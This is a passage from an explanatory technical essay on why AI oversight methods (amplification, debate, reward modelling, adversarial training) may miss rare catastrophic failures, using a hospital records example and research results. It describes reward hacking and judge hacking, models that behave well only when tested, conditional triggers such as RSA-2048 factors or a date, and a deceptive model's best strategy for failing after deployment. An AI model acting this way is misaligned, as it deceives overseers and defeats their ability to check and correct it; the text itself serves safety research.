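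Small errors break this chain. If each sub-answer is wrong 1 percent of the time, independently, and the final answer depends on 100 of them, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent. Christiano proposed reliability amplification in 2016 to counteract this. Three copies of the model discuss a decision, each proposes an action, and they vote on the proposals. In the simplest case, where every sound copy recognises the right answer, the vote fails only if at least two copies fail. With independent errors at rate p, the probability is

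3p²(1 − p) + p³.

At p = 1 percent, a vote of three is wrong about 0.03 percent of the time. If each of the 100 sub-answers comes from such a vote, the chance that at least one is wrong falls from 63 percent to about 3 percent. That is still higher than the 1 percent error rate each copy started with, and the next round of amplification starts from 3 percent. The table assumes 100 sub-answers, a vote of three on each, and perfect distillation.

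| Rounds completed | Error rate, starting from 1% | Error rate, starting from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 22% | 0.0027% |
| 3 | nearly 100% | 0.00002% |

Voting removes errors faster than decomposition adds them if the error rate is below about one in 300, so reliability improves from round to round. At higher error rates, the system gets worse. Christiano argues more generally that the two steps can work together if the initial error is small enough.

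The calculation depends heavily on the copies making errors independently, which copies with the same weights may not do. Suppose the model fails 80 percent of the time on 1.25 percent of questions and never fails on the rest. Its error rate is still 1 percent, but the majority is wrong on 1.12 percent of questions, which is slightly worse than a single copy.

Christiano treats inputs that reliably cause failure as a separate problem, which he calls security amplification. The aim is to start with a model for which such inputs are already hard to find and make them even harder to find. He proposes splitting the work among copies of the model so that each copy sees only short, simple messages, which gives an attacker fewer ways to mislead it. An input could still reliably cause failure if every piece of it looks harmless.

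Voting has other limits. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, copies that cannot agree on a good answer may do no better than picking at random. In a long project, three copies may each have a different plan, and if the copy whose plan is chosen fails, the other two may be unable to continue it. Christiano also assumes that the copies have roughly equal abilities, since a much more capable malicious copy could steer the discussion.

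Even if voting worked perfectly, distillation would reintroduce average-case error. The new model learns to match the team's answers on sampled questions, and it will not match them all. If the team is wrong on 0.03 percent of questions, and the distilled model wrongly departs from its answers on another 0.5 percent, the model starts the next round with an error rate of 0.53 percent, above the dividing line.

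### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised a more basic objection in a written exchange with Christiano. He thinks a model optimised for some loss will mostly minimise it but have "weird squiggles" in its behaviour around typical-looking inputs. He compares these to adversarial examples, inputs that look ordinary but make a trained model fail. He expects a powerful system to run into these failures because it will keep producing unusual inputs for itself as it works. He also doubts that more computing power would smooth them out.

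In amplification, each model helps to train the next, so Yudkowsky expected each model to pass on its defects. He also doubted that well-behaved parts make a well-behaved whole. A large group of people could follow instructions that together run a program none of them understands, and their good intentions would not affect what the program did. Christiano agreed that alignment does not carry over automatically. He aimed to combine the copies in a way that adds ability without adding harmful optimisation.

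Christiano proposed online training as an answer to the squiggles. The developers keep training on whatever strange inputs the system generates, and if his regret bound holds for neural networks, ordinary errors remain few. He agreed that this does not solve cases where even a few errors are too many, such as when a model mistakenly dismantles the mechanism that would have corrected it.

For that case he wants a model that stays well clear of anything irreversible. His modest requirement is that a model never try to break the training process, and he hopes training can search among models that meet it for one that also does its job well. Yudkowsky doubts that the requirement is simple for a learning system, because he thinks deferring to people is an unnatural pattern for a capable mind.

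Christiano guessed that about half of his disagreement with Yudkowsky was over whether amplification can work at all, and the other half over whether anything like gradient descent can deliver a worst-case guarantee. The regret bound in his reply does not settle the second question, because it limits the total loss over many decisions. A hospital whose model could take an irreversible action would have to side with Yudkowsky until someone showed that the wide margin exists.

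Christiano suggested how average performance might help to establish a worst-case guarantee. Developers could repeatedly ask an amplified system to find an input on which the current model behaves badly. If the system fails at this task 10 percent of the time, then only 10 percent of the tests are useless, which does not mean that the tested model fails on 10 percent of its inputs.

A reader objected that a system could do well at this on average and still fail on the one model that matters. Christiano answered that about half of the system's training tasks would concern that model, so it could not do well on average if it consistently failed on it. This answers the objection if the system is capable of the task. He admitted that literally asking for a bad input "won't work", and that making the request feasible was an important research goal.

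### Why an accurate reward model can mislead an agent

A reward model's average error is easy to estimate, and *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) shows when a small error leads to a good agent. The paper defines the error as the expected difference between the learned and true rewards over the training data distribution. It measures the agent's performance by regret, scaled so that the best possible policy scores 0 and the worst scores 1.

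The positive result for reward models is a worst-case guarantee. If every combination of situation and action has some chance of appearing in the data, then for any level of regret, a small enough error in the reward model keeps the agent's regret below that level, wherever the mistakes lie. However, the less likely the rarest combination is, the smaller the error has to be.

Their negative result explains why. Suppose a bad policy uses only combinations of situation and action whose total probability in the data is less than ε. Then a reward model can have an expected error below ε and still make that policy optimal, by giving those rare combinations the highest score and being right everywhere else.

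For example, suppose the hospital trains an agent to free up disk space.

| Action | Share of training data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compress old logs | 60% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Ask a technician | 39.9% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Delete the backups | 0.1% | 0 | 1 |

The reward model is exactly right on 99.9 percent of the data, and its expected error is 0.001. Before optimisation, the backups were deleted one time in a thousand. An agent that maximises the learned reward deletes them every time, because deletion is where the reward model overestimates most. The agent's regret is 1, the worst possible.

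To rule this out, the average error would have to be below 0.0009, because the learned reward for deletion must rise by at least 0.9 to catch up with compression, and deletion makes up 0.1 percent of the data. If deletion appeared once in a million examples, the error would have to be below 0.0000009. A developer can rarely estimate an average that precisely, and the more dangerous an action is, the less often anyone will have tried it while collecting data.

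Developers often add a penalty that keeps the agent close to its earlier behaviour. Fluri and colleagues show that even with this penalty, a reward model with low error can still lead to high regret. Leike and colleagues propose a more natural remedy, which is to keep correcting the reward model while the agent learns. The user sees the first deletion, gives it a low score, and the agent stops. This is good enough when the stakes are low, but for the hospital the first deletion is the catastrophe, unless it happens in a simulation or on a copy of the records.

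Recursive reward modelling adds another source of error. The assistants that help the user evaluate the next agent learned from their own reward models, so if they have learned to overrate an action, the user may overrate it too.

### What researchers have measured

The theorems hold under conditions that nobody can fully verify for a large model, so a developer also needs experiments. Two early experiments tested whether assistance improves a weak judge's average accuracy. Irving and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise handwritten digits from only a few pixels. With six pixels it was right 59.4 percent of the time, and when two debating agents chose the pixels its accuracy rose to 88.9 percent. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people who consulted an unreliable chat assistant on difficult questions did substantially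 better than they had alone, and better than the assistant did alone.

Neither result shows what happens when a model trains for a long time against the judge and has an incentive to fool it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using competition-style mathematics problems. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the judge read a proposed solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct, and the reward was the share of favourable votes. In the debate version, a second copy of the model wrote a critique before the judge voted, and its reward was the share of votes against the solution. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

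In the baseline, the reward went up while the accuracy of the answers eventually went down. The model had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, which is a form of reward hacking. Under debate, the judge's verdicts matched the truth closely for much longer. The accuracy of the answers peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level, compared with peaks of 72.6 percent in the baseline and 77.3 percent for a model trained directly on the correct answers.

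Kenton and colleagues consider this stability more important than the two-point gain. On a real task without known answers, a developer could not tell when the baseline had peaked and training should stop.

The result depended on a word limit. Without one, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. A limit of up to 150 words prevented the hacking, but it also stops the critic from explaining a complicated flaw. When they weakened the judge further, hacking came faster, but an extra round in which the first model answered the critique offset this.

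Other recent studies, as Kenton and colleagues summarise them, are less encouraging. Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment and found that accuracy rose while the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. Gould and colleagues (2026) selected the best of several critiques as a stand-in for training, and found that critiques improved accuracy but optimising the critic added little. Elasky and colleagues (2026) found that debate without training helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Debate seems to help under some conditions, and a developer would need to test whether those conditions hold for their task.

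These results are not evidence about rare failures. Kenton and colleagues split their problems randomly into training and test halves, so the test problems came from the same distribution as the training problems. Even the best debate-trained model got about a quarter of the test problems wrong. That is a respectable score in mathematics, and the wrong answers caused no harm.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) measures how oversight changes as the gap in ability between overseers and the systems they oversee grows. It gives both Elo scores, the ratings used in chess, in four games: Mafia, Debate, Backdoor Code and Wargames. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a program and the other has to find it. A player rated 400 points higher than its opponent should win about ten times for each loss.

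The study also considers nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. When the final system was 400 points stronger than the first overseer, the estimated chance of success was 51.7 percent for Debate and between 9.4 and 13.5 percent for the other three games. These figures are also averages, since they are win rates over many games, and they come from a model of how the games scale. But a nested scheme works only if every step succeeds. If five independent steps each succeed 90 percent of the time, all five succeed together only 59 percent of the time, so a developer who measured each step separately could miss how often the whole scheme fails.

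## Why rare failures survive an accurate training signal

Even if debate, amplification and reward modelling worked perfectly, so that the overseer scored every output it saw correctly, a model trained on those scores could still fail catastrophically, because the overseer only scores outputs that come up in training. A dangerous input may be too rare to come up or may not exist yet, and some inputs are impossible for anyone to produce during training.

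### Failures too rare to sample

Say one request in ten million makes the hospital's model delete the backups, and training uses a million requests from the same distribution. The chance that none of them triggers the deletion is

(1 − 0.0000001)^1,000,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90.

So there is about a 90 percent chance that the perfect overseer never sees the failure. An example that never appears contributes no gradient to SGD. Updates from other examples might happen to remove the failure, but none of them target it. Training on the same million requests again doesn't help, because the failure still isn't among them. If the hospital then uses the model for ten million requests, the chance of at least one deletion is 63 percent.

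If the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in N independent trials is (1 − p)^N. This drops to 5 percent when p is about 3/N, so statisticians use 3/N as a 95 percent upper bound on the rate after N clean trials. A million clean trials therefore give an upper bound of three in a million. The hospital needed a rate of roughly one in a hundred million to keep its risk at 1 percent over a million uses, and it would need 300 million clean trials to support that figure.

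The 3/N rule gives the highest plausible failure rate given the data. A developer may prefer the probability of at least one failure in deployment, which *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Evan Hubinger, 2019) derives. Suppose the model has behaved acceptably at all m training steps and will take n steps in deployment, and that each step fails independently with the same unknown probability p. Before training, the developer treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior).

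After m clean steps, low values of p become more plausible than high ones. By Bayes' rule, the new probability density is (m + 1)(1 − p)^m. For each value of p, the chance that deployment is clean too is (1 − p)^n. Averaging over the possible values gives

P(no failure in deployment) = ∫₀¹ (m + 1)(1 − p)^(m+n) dp = (m + 1)/(m + n + 1),

and therefore

P(at least one failure in deployment) = n/(m + n + 1).

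If training and deployment are equally long (m = n), the chance of failure is almost exactly one half, whether each lasts a thousand steps or a billion. If training is a hundred times longer than deployment (m = 100n), the chance is about 1 percent. For a popular model, however, deployment is usually longer, and if it is a hundred times longer than training, the chance is 99 percent.

The uniform prior is conservative, as Hubinger says, because it amounts to expecting, before any training, that the model will fail half the time. A more optimistic developer might start as if they had already seen k clean steps, which changes the result to n/(m + k + n + 1). But this makes little difference unless k is comparable to the length of the deployment, and it is hard to see what would justify assuming a billion unobserved clean steps.

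### When disaster takes several failures

The odds improve a lot if a single failure is survivable. With the same prior, the chance of at least d failures in deployment is close to (n/(m + n))^d. Hubinger reached a similar approximation by numerical optimisation. If a disaster that requires one failure has probability ε, then a disaster that requires d failures has probability of roughly ε^d.

| Length of training | One failure is enough | Two are needed | Three are needed |
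|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 of deployment | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Equal to deployment | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 10 times deployment | 9% | 0.8% | 0.08% |
| 100 times deployment | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |

If the failures must also be consecutive, the chance falls by roughly a further factor of n^(d−1). For a million deployment steps, a hundred million training steps and two consecutive failures, Hubinger's more exact approximation gives a chance of about four in ten billion.

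A hospital can use this by having its backup system delete nothing until it has received two separate requests a day apart, so that one bad output is no longer enough to cause a deletion. Hubinger expects online training to help in the same way, by raising the number of bad actions needed before the situation becomes irrecoverable. Online training does not otherwise improve the ratio of m to n, because m counts only steps where a failure would have been recoverable, and a model that keeps learning during deployment still faces decisions where a failure would be irrecoverable.

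The figures in the two right-hand columns assume independent failures. If a misleading note in a patient's file causes the first deletion request and is still there the next day, it will probably cause the second as well. The true risk is then much closer to the column for a single failure. A second request protects the hospital only if it differs from the first in some way, such as coming from a model with different training or needing a person's approval.

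### When deployment inputs differ

The arithmetic so far assumes that deployment inputs come from the training distribution. When they don't, a clean training record can quickly lose its value.

If no kind of input is more than W times as common in deployment as in training, the failure rate in deployment is at most W times the rate in training. This bound is useful when W is small. After a million clean trials, for example, W = 10 raises the upper bound on the failure rate from three in a million to three in a hundred thousand. Now suppose that requests sent during a ransomware attack make up one in ten million training inputs, but one in ten inputs on the day the hospital is attacked. W is then a million and the bound is 3, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The model may still handle those requests well, but the clean trials are no evidence that it does.

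For a kind of input absent from training, m is 0, and Hubinger's formula becomes n/(n + 1). After 99 such requests, the chance of at least one failure is 99 percent. That figure mostly reflects the pessimism of the uniform prior, so it is not a forecast. But the million clean steps are no evidence about the new inputs unless there is some reason to think that good behaviour carries over.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* explains that optimising an agent against a reward model can also cause a distribution shift, even if nothing changes in the outside world. This is how the agent trained to free up disk space came to delete the backups every time.

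A distribution shift is most dangerous when the model stays competent. Suppose an agent is trained to keep a records system below its storage limit, and a warning light turns off whenever it succeeds. Freeing up space and turning off the light earn identical scores in training. In a new system where the agent has permission to disable the warning, an agent that learned to turn off the light will disable it, and may do so skilfully. The overseer could not tell the two aims apart in training, even though it scored every output correctly. Hubinger describes this as capabilities generalising while the objective does not. It is one form of the inner alignment problem, the problem of getting a model to pursue the objective it was trained on.

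### Conditional failure and RSA-2048

A conditional failure is bad behaviour that appears only when the input has a particular feature. If the feature is common, training will expose the failure. Christiano gives the example of a feature that training cannot produce.

A model could behave perfectly unless its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, the factoring challenge that caused trouble for debate judges. To check for them, the model only has to multiply two numbers and compare the result with one it has memorised. To trigger the failure in training, the developers would have to factor RSA-2048, which nobody is known to have done. They couldn't realistically guess the factors, because each has about 300 digits. The model would therefore give a good output on every training input, every score would be correct, and the average loss would be as low as possible. The model would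 still fail if someone later published the factors and they appeared in its input.

The developers could hope to find the one-in-ten-million failure by collecting a hundred million samples. The RSA failure never occurs on today's inputs, so no training set drawn from them would be large enough to include it.

The factors of RSA-2048 are the cleanest example of a large family of triggers that are easier to check than to produce. Nobody expects a model to wait for those factors in particular, but a model trained on web text might condition on the date and misbehave only in 2030. Developers can write "2030" at the top of a prompt but cannot write that year's news, so a model that looks for several consistent signs of the date would be hard to fool. Hubinger also considers a model that waits for a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture about prime numbers. An adversary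 can show that a triggering input exists for RSA-2048, because the number certainly has factors, but cannot show this for the Riemann Hypothesis, because there may be no proof to find.

A model could acquire such a condition by accident, but the worrying case is a deceptive model, which behaves well in training to preserve a different aim for later. It has a reason to look for signs that training is over, and it can use whichever sign is most reliable. Hubinger adds the case of a model that has no such plan yet, and behaves well only because it has not had the time or information to work out that deception would serve its aim. The overseer would be right to report that nothing is wrong with this model, and the trigger is a situation that lets it think for longer. Other AI systems might deliberately look for such situations.

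Relaxed adversarial training tries to get around the difficulty by letting the adversary describe the trigger instead of producing it.

### What the calculation needs from the model

Hubinger's formula uses the same p for training and deployment. If the model can tell the two apart, it can have a different failure rate in each, and m training steps without a failure are evidence only about the training rate. In the extreme case, the model fails with probability 0 at every training step and probability 1 at its first opportunity afterwards. When m = 100n, the formula would give a risk of 1 percent even though the model is certain to fail.

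The training and deployment inputs therefore have to be independent samples from one distribution, with no difference that the model can detect, even one that the developers miss. A model trained on many descriptions of how companies test AI systems may detect a fictional company name or an unusually tidy file system that its testers overlooked.

If the developers could achieve this, the calculation would hold up surprisingly well, even against a deceptive model. Suppose the model wants to fail at least once in deployment, cannot tell when deployment begins, and loses its chance if it fails in training. All it can do is choose a probability p of failing at each step. Its chance of success is

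(1 − p)^m × [1 − (1 − p)^n],

which is highest when (1 − p)^n = m/(m + n). A model that follows this strategy and gets through training will fail in deployment with probability n/(m + n), almost the same as in the innocent case. With a hundred times more training than deployment, that is again about 1 percent. The model would also have only a 37 percent chance of getting through training, so its overall chance of success is below 0.4 percent.

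Even with an accurate training signal, a model's failures may be concentrated on a rare kind of input. Suppose one request in a million involves backups, and the model fails on one in ten of those requests but never on any others. Its average failure rate is one in ten million, which is accurate but far lower than its failure rate on requests that involve backups.

Hubinger suggests two ways to make training and deployment look alike. Developers could use the model only on inputs that it would consider typical of training, or train it to forget what it knows about the differences. Both methods require a way to read the model's beliefs. A hospital that used the first method would also have to do without the model on days when something unusual was happening.

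### Covert actions and awareness of being tested

Current models do notice when they are being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to think through written rules before acting. The rules forbade covert actions, such as secretly breaking an instruction or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across more than 180 environments chosen to be very different from the training data, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent.

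That is a thirtyfold improvement, and it carried over to situations the model had not trained on. But at a rate of 0.4 percent, or one in 250, a model would almost certainly take a covert action at least once in two thousand such situations. The environments were built to tempt the model, so the rate in ordinary use could well be lower.

It could also be higher, because o3 often wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested. The model took fewer covert actions when the researchers made it more aware of this, and more when they made it less aware, so they could not rule out that part of the improvement came from recognising tests.

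Suppose a model recognises 90 percent of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but takes covert actions in 4 percent of the rest. Its measured rate of covert action is 0.4 percent, but in deployment, where nothing looks like a test, the rate is 4 percent. A second model that takes covert actions in 0.4 percent of cases, both in tests and in deployment, would get the same score. More tests of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the 0.4 percent but wouldn't help distinguish the two models.

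Newer models have replaced o3, so the exact rates matter less now than the difficulty of interpreting them. The study also did not cover a model that had deceived its developers throughout training, which is the hardest version of Hubinger's case.

### Nayebi's lower bounds

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) proves limits on how far a cleverer way of exchanging information between people and AI systems could reduce the number of samples needed to find rare failures.

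In Nayebi's model, a group of agents, some human and some AI, have different beliefs about which of D possible states the world is in. They exchange messages until their estimates of how well things are going differ by at most ε, with probability above 1 − δ, on each of M objectives. Nayebi deliberately assumes that the agents are honest and rational, because a task that is hard under these favorable conditions should be at least as hard for real agents.

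The result closest to the sampling problem concerns agents with limited computing power. They can learn about each other's beliefs only by drawing samples, which they use to estimate what the others expect. Nayebi shows that for any protocol of this kind, there is a task and a pair of agents whose beliefs differ by at least ν and who must draw on the order of 1/ν samples before sending their first message.

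If two agents disagree only about a state that appears once in ten million draws, they need about ten million draws to discover the disagreement. In Nayebi's construction, the probability of the rare state, ν, shrinks in proportion to e^(−D) as the number of states, D, grows. Ignoring constant factors, 20 states require about 485 million samples, and 30 states require about ten trillion.

A second bound applies to agents with unlimited computing power. The number of bits that N such agents must exchange is at least proportional to

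MN²[Dν + log(1/ε)].

This bound grows only in proportion to D, but D can be enormous, since 300 yes-or-no facts about a hospital already give 2³⁰⁰ states. The bound also assumes that each bit of a message changes the relative likelihood of two states by at most a constant factor, so no single message can settle everything. It further assumes that the agents reach a shared starting belief by a particular method and that their initial knowledge fits together in a particular way.

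Nayebi concludes that "reward hacking is globally inevitable" because finite samples will always cover rare, high-loss states too thinly. This is stronger than what the theorems establish. Both bounds concern the worst possible problem, and the exponential one depends on choosing a dangerous state that becomes exponentially rare as D grows. If that state instead has a fixed probability of one in ten million, the bound stays at around ten million samples whatever D is. The theorems rule out an efficient sampling protocol that succeeds on every possible problem, but they do not show that any particular model will exploit any particular reward. The sampling bound also does not rule out methods that look inside a model, since its agents can only draw samples and evaluate outcomes.

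His practical advice, to concentrate oversight on the parts of the state space that matter most for safety, holds up better. Suppose requests involving backups make up one in a million of the hospital's inputs. A million random samples would contain about one of them. If the developers instead write 10,000 realistic backup requests and the model handles them all safely, the 3/N rule bounds its failure rate on such requests at three in ten thousand. Because these requests are so rare, they would then add at most three in ten billion to the overall failure rate. Getting the same assurance from random sampling would take ten billion trials without a failure.

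The saving depends on the written requests resembling the real ones and on somebody having thought of backups. If the same model has a conditional failure involving patient transfers, the 10,000 requests won't reveal it.

### Why good average behaviour may still generalise

The arithmetic so far has treated a model's behavior on a rare input as independent of its behavior on other inputs. But neural networks don't learn each input separately, and a natural reply is that a model that behaves well on millions of varied requests has probably learned something general about behaving well. For example, a model that has refused ten thousand differently worded requests to delete live records will very likely refuse the next one, even if its wording is new.

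There is evidence that good behavior learned in training can extend to rare inputs. o3's covert actions dropped in environments far from its training data, and awareness of tests seems unlikely to explain the whole drop. Christiano's argument that never attacking the training process is a modest requirement also supports this, because a simple rule that holds on common inputs may well hold on rare ones. If training tends to find simple rules, it is more likely to find "never delete the backups" than "never delete the backups unless the input contains the factors of RSA-2048".

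But these two rules give the same output on every training input, so a perfect overseer gives them the same scores. Any preference for the first has to come from the network's structure and the way SGD searches. Researchers call these tendencies inductive biases, and nobody can yet predict them well enough to bound the result. Simplicity is also less reassuring for other pairs of rules. "Do what the user wants" is not obviously simpler than "do what gets a high score", and the two may lead to different behavior only when the model has a chance to tamper with the scoring.

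How strongly a clean record supports the claim that a model never fails depends on which alternatives the developer takes seriously. Suppose a developer initially considers it equally likely that the model never fails and that it fails in a certain proportion of cases, and then observes clean training samples.

| The alternative to a model that never fails | Probability of "never fails" after 1 million clean samples | After 100 million |
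|---|---|---|
| Fails once in 1,000 | practically 100% | practically 100% |
| Fails once in 10 million | 52.5% | 99.995% |
| Fails only on a condition absent from training | 50% | 50% |

In the first row, good average behaviour settles the question almost immediately. In the second, it eventually would if the developer could collect enough samples. In the last, the probability never changes, so a developer who wants better than even odds has to look for the condition directly or find out what the model has learned.

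## Adversarial training: finding failures and training on them

Adversarial training is the most direct way to look for a hidden condition. An adversary, which can be a person, a program or another model, searches for inputs that make the model fail. The developers train the model on those inputs, and the adversary searches again. Because the adversary chooses its inputs, it can find failures that a million ordinary requests would miss. But it can only find failures triggered by inputs it is able to produce, so a model that withstands one adversary may still fail against a better one.

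### The procedure

For the hospital's record-keeping model, the steps would go roughly like this.

1. Define the catastrophe. "Destroys patient records that nobody can restore" is usable. "Harms patients" is so vague that two people would label the same transcript differently.
2. Build a trusted labeller, which plays the part of Christiano's catastrophe oracle. Test it on transcripts where the answer is already known, including some in which the harm is disguised.
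3. Search for inputs that make the model cause the catastrophe, using a simulation or a copy of the records.
4. Label what the search finds, so that training does not punish harmless behaviour that merely looked alarming.
5. Retrain the model on the confirmed failures together with ordinary work. A model that trains only on failures may learn to refuse everything.
6. Search afresh, preferably with new people and new methods. Replaying the old failures shows only that the model has learned those.
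7. Stop when a search of a size fixed in advance finds nothing, and check that the model still does its job.

The labeller may cost too much to run on every output once the model is in use. The catastrophe detector for an engineering assistant in the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* has the same problem. If the hospital can run the labeller on every output, it should do that as well.

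Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* sets up the search for failures as a game in which the agent takes turns with an adversary that plays the part of the environment. If the transcript is catastrophic, it goes into the agent's training data with a reward of −1 and into the adversary's with a reward of +1, and the count of harmless games resets to zero. If the transcript is harmless, the adversary gets −1 and they play again. Once the adversary has failed enough times in a row, the agent goes on to a real episode. Resetting the count matters because retraining produces a different model, and harmless games with the old model are weak evidence about the new one.

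If the adversary loses 300 games in a row, the 3/N rule gives an upper bound of about 1 percent on its chance of winning a game. But this bounds only the adversary's rate of success. An adversary that cannot produce the factors of RSA-2048 will lose every game against an agent that misbehaves only when it sees them.

The strength of the adversary therefore matters more than the number of games. In *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) report that many image classifiers looked robust against weak adversaries but got essentially nothing right against stronger ones. They also describe agents that navigated three-dimensional mazes as well as humans on average, but never reached the goal in some surprisingly simple mazes found by adversarial search.

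Searching also gets harder over time, because testers find the easy failures first. Christiano imagines that the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds to find, so the twentieth would take 12 days and the thirtieth 34 years. A widely used model meets far more situations than any team of testers can try, so the thirtieth failure may occur in use before testers find it. Christiano does not expect adversarial training to work on its own.

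He is more hopeful if amplification can produce an overseer considerably more capable than the model being trained. He thinks much of the older pessimism about reliability came from people who pictured a model much smarter than its overseer. An amplified overseer could help search for failures as well as label transcripts, although it may then miss the same kinds of failure in both tasks.

### Testing dangerous inputs more often

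An adversary does not need to know exactly where a failure lies. *Online Learning 2*, which develops an idea from the alignment researcher Jessica Taylor, shows how much a rough guess can help. It treats the search as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, in this case candidate models. During an exploration phase, the learner can try any of K candidates and let them fail, because the failures happen in simulation. It must then choose one to deploy.

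Each candidate i earns a reward R(x, i) of at most b on input x and runs a risk of catastrophe C(x, i). The learner wants the candidate with the highest average of

R(x, i) − C(x, i)/τ,

where τ is the tolerated risk. If τ is one in a million, a certain catastrophe costs a million units, while a good answer earns perhaps one. An average like this is very hard to estimate from ordinary inputs, because almost every sample lies between 0 and 1 and the rare exception is enormous. To find a candidate within ε of the best with probability 1 − δ, a standard method needs a number of tests proportional to

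K(b + 1/τ)² ln(1/δ)/ε².

Now suppose the developers have a proposal distribution, a guess at which inputs are likely to cause a catastrophe. They test the candidates on inputs drawn from this guess and scale each penalty down to allow for having over-sampled the dangerous cases. They also cap the penalty, since a candidate that has already lost more than it could ever earn is out of the running. The number of tests becomes proportional to

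K(b + a(ε + b))² ln(1/δ)/ε²,

where a measures how bad the guess may be. Take all the inputs on which a given candidate would cause a catastrophe, weighted by how often they occur and how likely they are to cause one. The guess must give each of them at least 1/a of its share.

With b = 1, ε = 0.1, τ at one in a million and a = 100, the squared term falls from about a trillion to 12,321, so the learner needs roughly 80 million times fewer tests, ignoring constant factors. Tightening τ to one in a billion would not raise the 12,321. One of the proposal's developers says the dependence on a² is probably unnecessary, so the reduction could be larger.

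The method still works if the guess is a hundred times too low for a dangerous input. But the guess cannot leave the input out, because then no finite value of *a* satisfies the condition. The condition also has to hold for every candidate, including ones that fail in ways nobody has thought of, and the developers have to know the distribution of deployment inputs. *Online Learning 2* acknowledges that these requirements look very hard to meet. The analysis shows that a good guess can replace a vast number of samples, but it doesn't show how to get one.

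### Learning where to look from weaker agents

Guesses about where a model will fail can come from its own training history. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) tested two agents in simulation, a driver that failed if it hit a wall and a humanoid that failed if it fell over. The humanoid had trained for 300,000 episodes and fell about once in 110,000. A tester using random starting positions would need about 330,000 episodes, more than the entire training run, to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it fall at least once.

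Uesato and colleagues instead trained a neural network to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions. The finished agents failed too rarely to provide much training data, so they trained the network on episodes from earlier in training, when the agents failed more often. To find a failure, they drew many random starting conditions, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. The table gives the median number of episodes before the first failure, over five agents of each kind.

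| Agent | Random testing | Guided search | Median saving per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

A less demanding alternative for the humanoid was to replay the starting positions that had caused falls during training. This took a median of 10,000 episodes, and predicting new dangerous positions worked much better.

Testers can also use the same predictor to estimate how often the agent fails. Testing only dangerous cases would exaggerate the failure rate, so they weight each result by how often its starting condition occurs naturally, divided by how often they chose it. Suppose one hospital request in a million involves backups, and the testers make half of their 10,000 tests backup requests. Each of those tests gets a weight of 0.000001/0.5 = 0.000002. If the agent fails on 5 of them and on nothing else, the estimated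 failure rate is 5 × 0.000002/10,000, or one in a billion.

Uesato and colleagues prove that the most precise estimate of the failure rate comes from choosing each starting condition with probability proportional to its natural frequency times the square root of its failure probability. If two conditions occur equally often, one that fails 1 percent of the time should be tested 100 times as often as one that fails 0.0001 percent of the time, although it is 10,000 times as likely to fail. Testing only the worst cases would give a poor estimate of how often the others fail.

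Weighting gives the right answer on average as long as every failing input has some chance of selection, but a single estimate can still be far off. Suppose the model always fails on a kind of request that makes up one in a million inputs, and the predictor doesn't flag it as risky, so it also makes up one in a million tests. About 99 percent of the time, 10,000 tests would include no such request and the estimate would be zero. The rest of the time, the estimate would be about a hundred times too high.

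The predictor also helps only if strong agents fail in the same kinds of situations as weak ones. A humanoid that has nearly learned to balance probably still struggles with the awkward poses that used to topple it. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is insufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones. A model that learns to behave well only while someone is testing it would fail in this way.

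### Redwood's story filter

In 2022 Redwood Research, a non-profit alignment laboratory, tried the whole procedure on the story filter, a classifier meant to block any proposed sentence in which a character is injured. No program could check the classifier's decisions. Ziegler and colleagues wanted to see how close adversarial training could bring it to never failing.

Contractors labelled the data, and anything they marked "Unsure" counted as injurious in training, which pushed the classifier towards caution. After training a baseline classifier, the researchers ran three rounds of attack. In the first, contractors wrote passages that described an injury but got a low score from the classifier, which added 1,492 training examples. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased such passages and people checked the results, which added 12,514. In the third, contractors rewrote injurious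 passages with a software tool, which added 4,904. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on everything collected so far, removing enough ordinary examples to keep the total at 166,210.

Ziegler and colleagues next chose a threshold, the score above which the classifier blocks a sentence. During the attacks, an attack succeeded if its passage scored below 0.05. For the final system, they set the threshold as low as they could without noticeably lowering the quality of the stories, which gave values between 0.0017 and 0.0021. The filter therefore blocked a sentence even if the classifier gave it only about a one in 500 chance of containing an injury. They tested all four classifiers on 100,033 fresh passages, of which 2,447 were injurious.

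| Classifier | Injurious passages missed | Safe passages rejected | Preference for filtered text (50% = no loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
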